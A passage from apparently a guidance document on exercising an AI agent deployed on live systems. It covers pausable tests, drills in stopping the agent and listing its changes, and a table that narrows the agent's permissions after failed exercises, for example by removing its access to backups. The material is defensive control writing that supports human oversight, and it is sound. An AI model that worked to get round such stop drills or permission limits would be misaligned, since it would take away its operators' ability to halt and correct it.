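A realistic test can cause the outage it is supposed to prepare staff for. For simulated attacks on live systems, CPMI-IOSCO advises having a small control team that knows about the test and can pause it, for example when a real attack begins or when the next step might damage a critical system. The testers can show the defenders a dangerous step later, under supervision. When testing an agent on live systems, staff can start with one unimportant server and confirm that they can reconnect it before letting the agent isolate it.

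Another problem is that a scripted exercise can only include failures that somebody has imagined, and staff who have played the same scenario twice will remember the answers. It helps to have someone outside the team choose the failure, or to run the exercise without the one engineer who always knows what to do. In simulated attacks, CPMI-IOSCO lets the attackers depart from their plan if they see a new way in. A tester who holds the agent's credentials in a duplicate network could have the same freedom.

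Exercise results also go out of date. Grance and colleagues note that US federal agencies have to exercise or test their contingency plans and incident response at least once a year. An agent's underlying model could change several times between two exercises. CPMI-IOSCO recommends testing before and after any significant change, with more effort for more important changes, and warns that a change to a backup system can leave it unable to restore anything. A team can repeat only the part of the exercise the change affects. A new model or tool calls for another drill in stopping the agent and listing the changes it made, and a new backup product calls for another test restoration.

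Even recent drill results come from very few attempts. A team that met its RTO in all five drills could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, by the formula used earlier for error-free cases. The team should plan around its slowest recovery time and leave a margin.

### Changing permissions after an exercise

CPMI-IOSCO suggests a review within 24 to 72 hours of an exercise, without blame, that gives each correction an owner and a deadline. Some corrections take months, and the agent's permissions should reflect the weakness in the meantime:

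| Result of the exercise | Change to the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| Nobody on the night shift could stop the agent | It needs approval for every action at night |
| Listing its changes took too long | A lower cap on changes per hour |
| A backup failed to restore | No permission to delete or overwrite that data |
| The agent's credential could reach the backups | Immediate removal of that access |
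| Analysts could not cope without the agent | No further work moves to it until enough people can take over |

The team should reverse each change only after repeating the step that failed. Even after a successful exercise, promotion depends on the agent's error record, because being able to recover from mistakes doesn't make them rarer. The exercise limits how much authority the organisation can safely grant. For payroll, the person accountable for the agent could write the measured times beside its permissions, so that anyone who proposes 200 changes an hour can see that the last exercise supported only 100.
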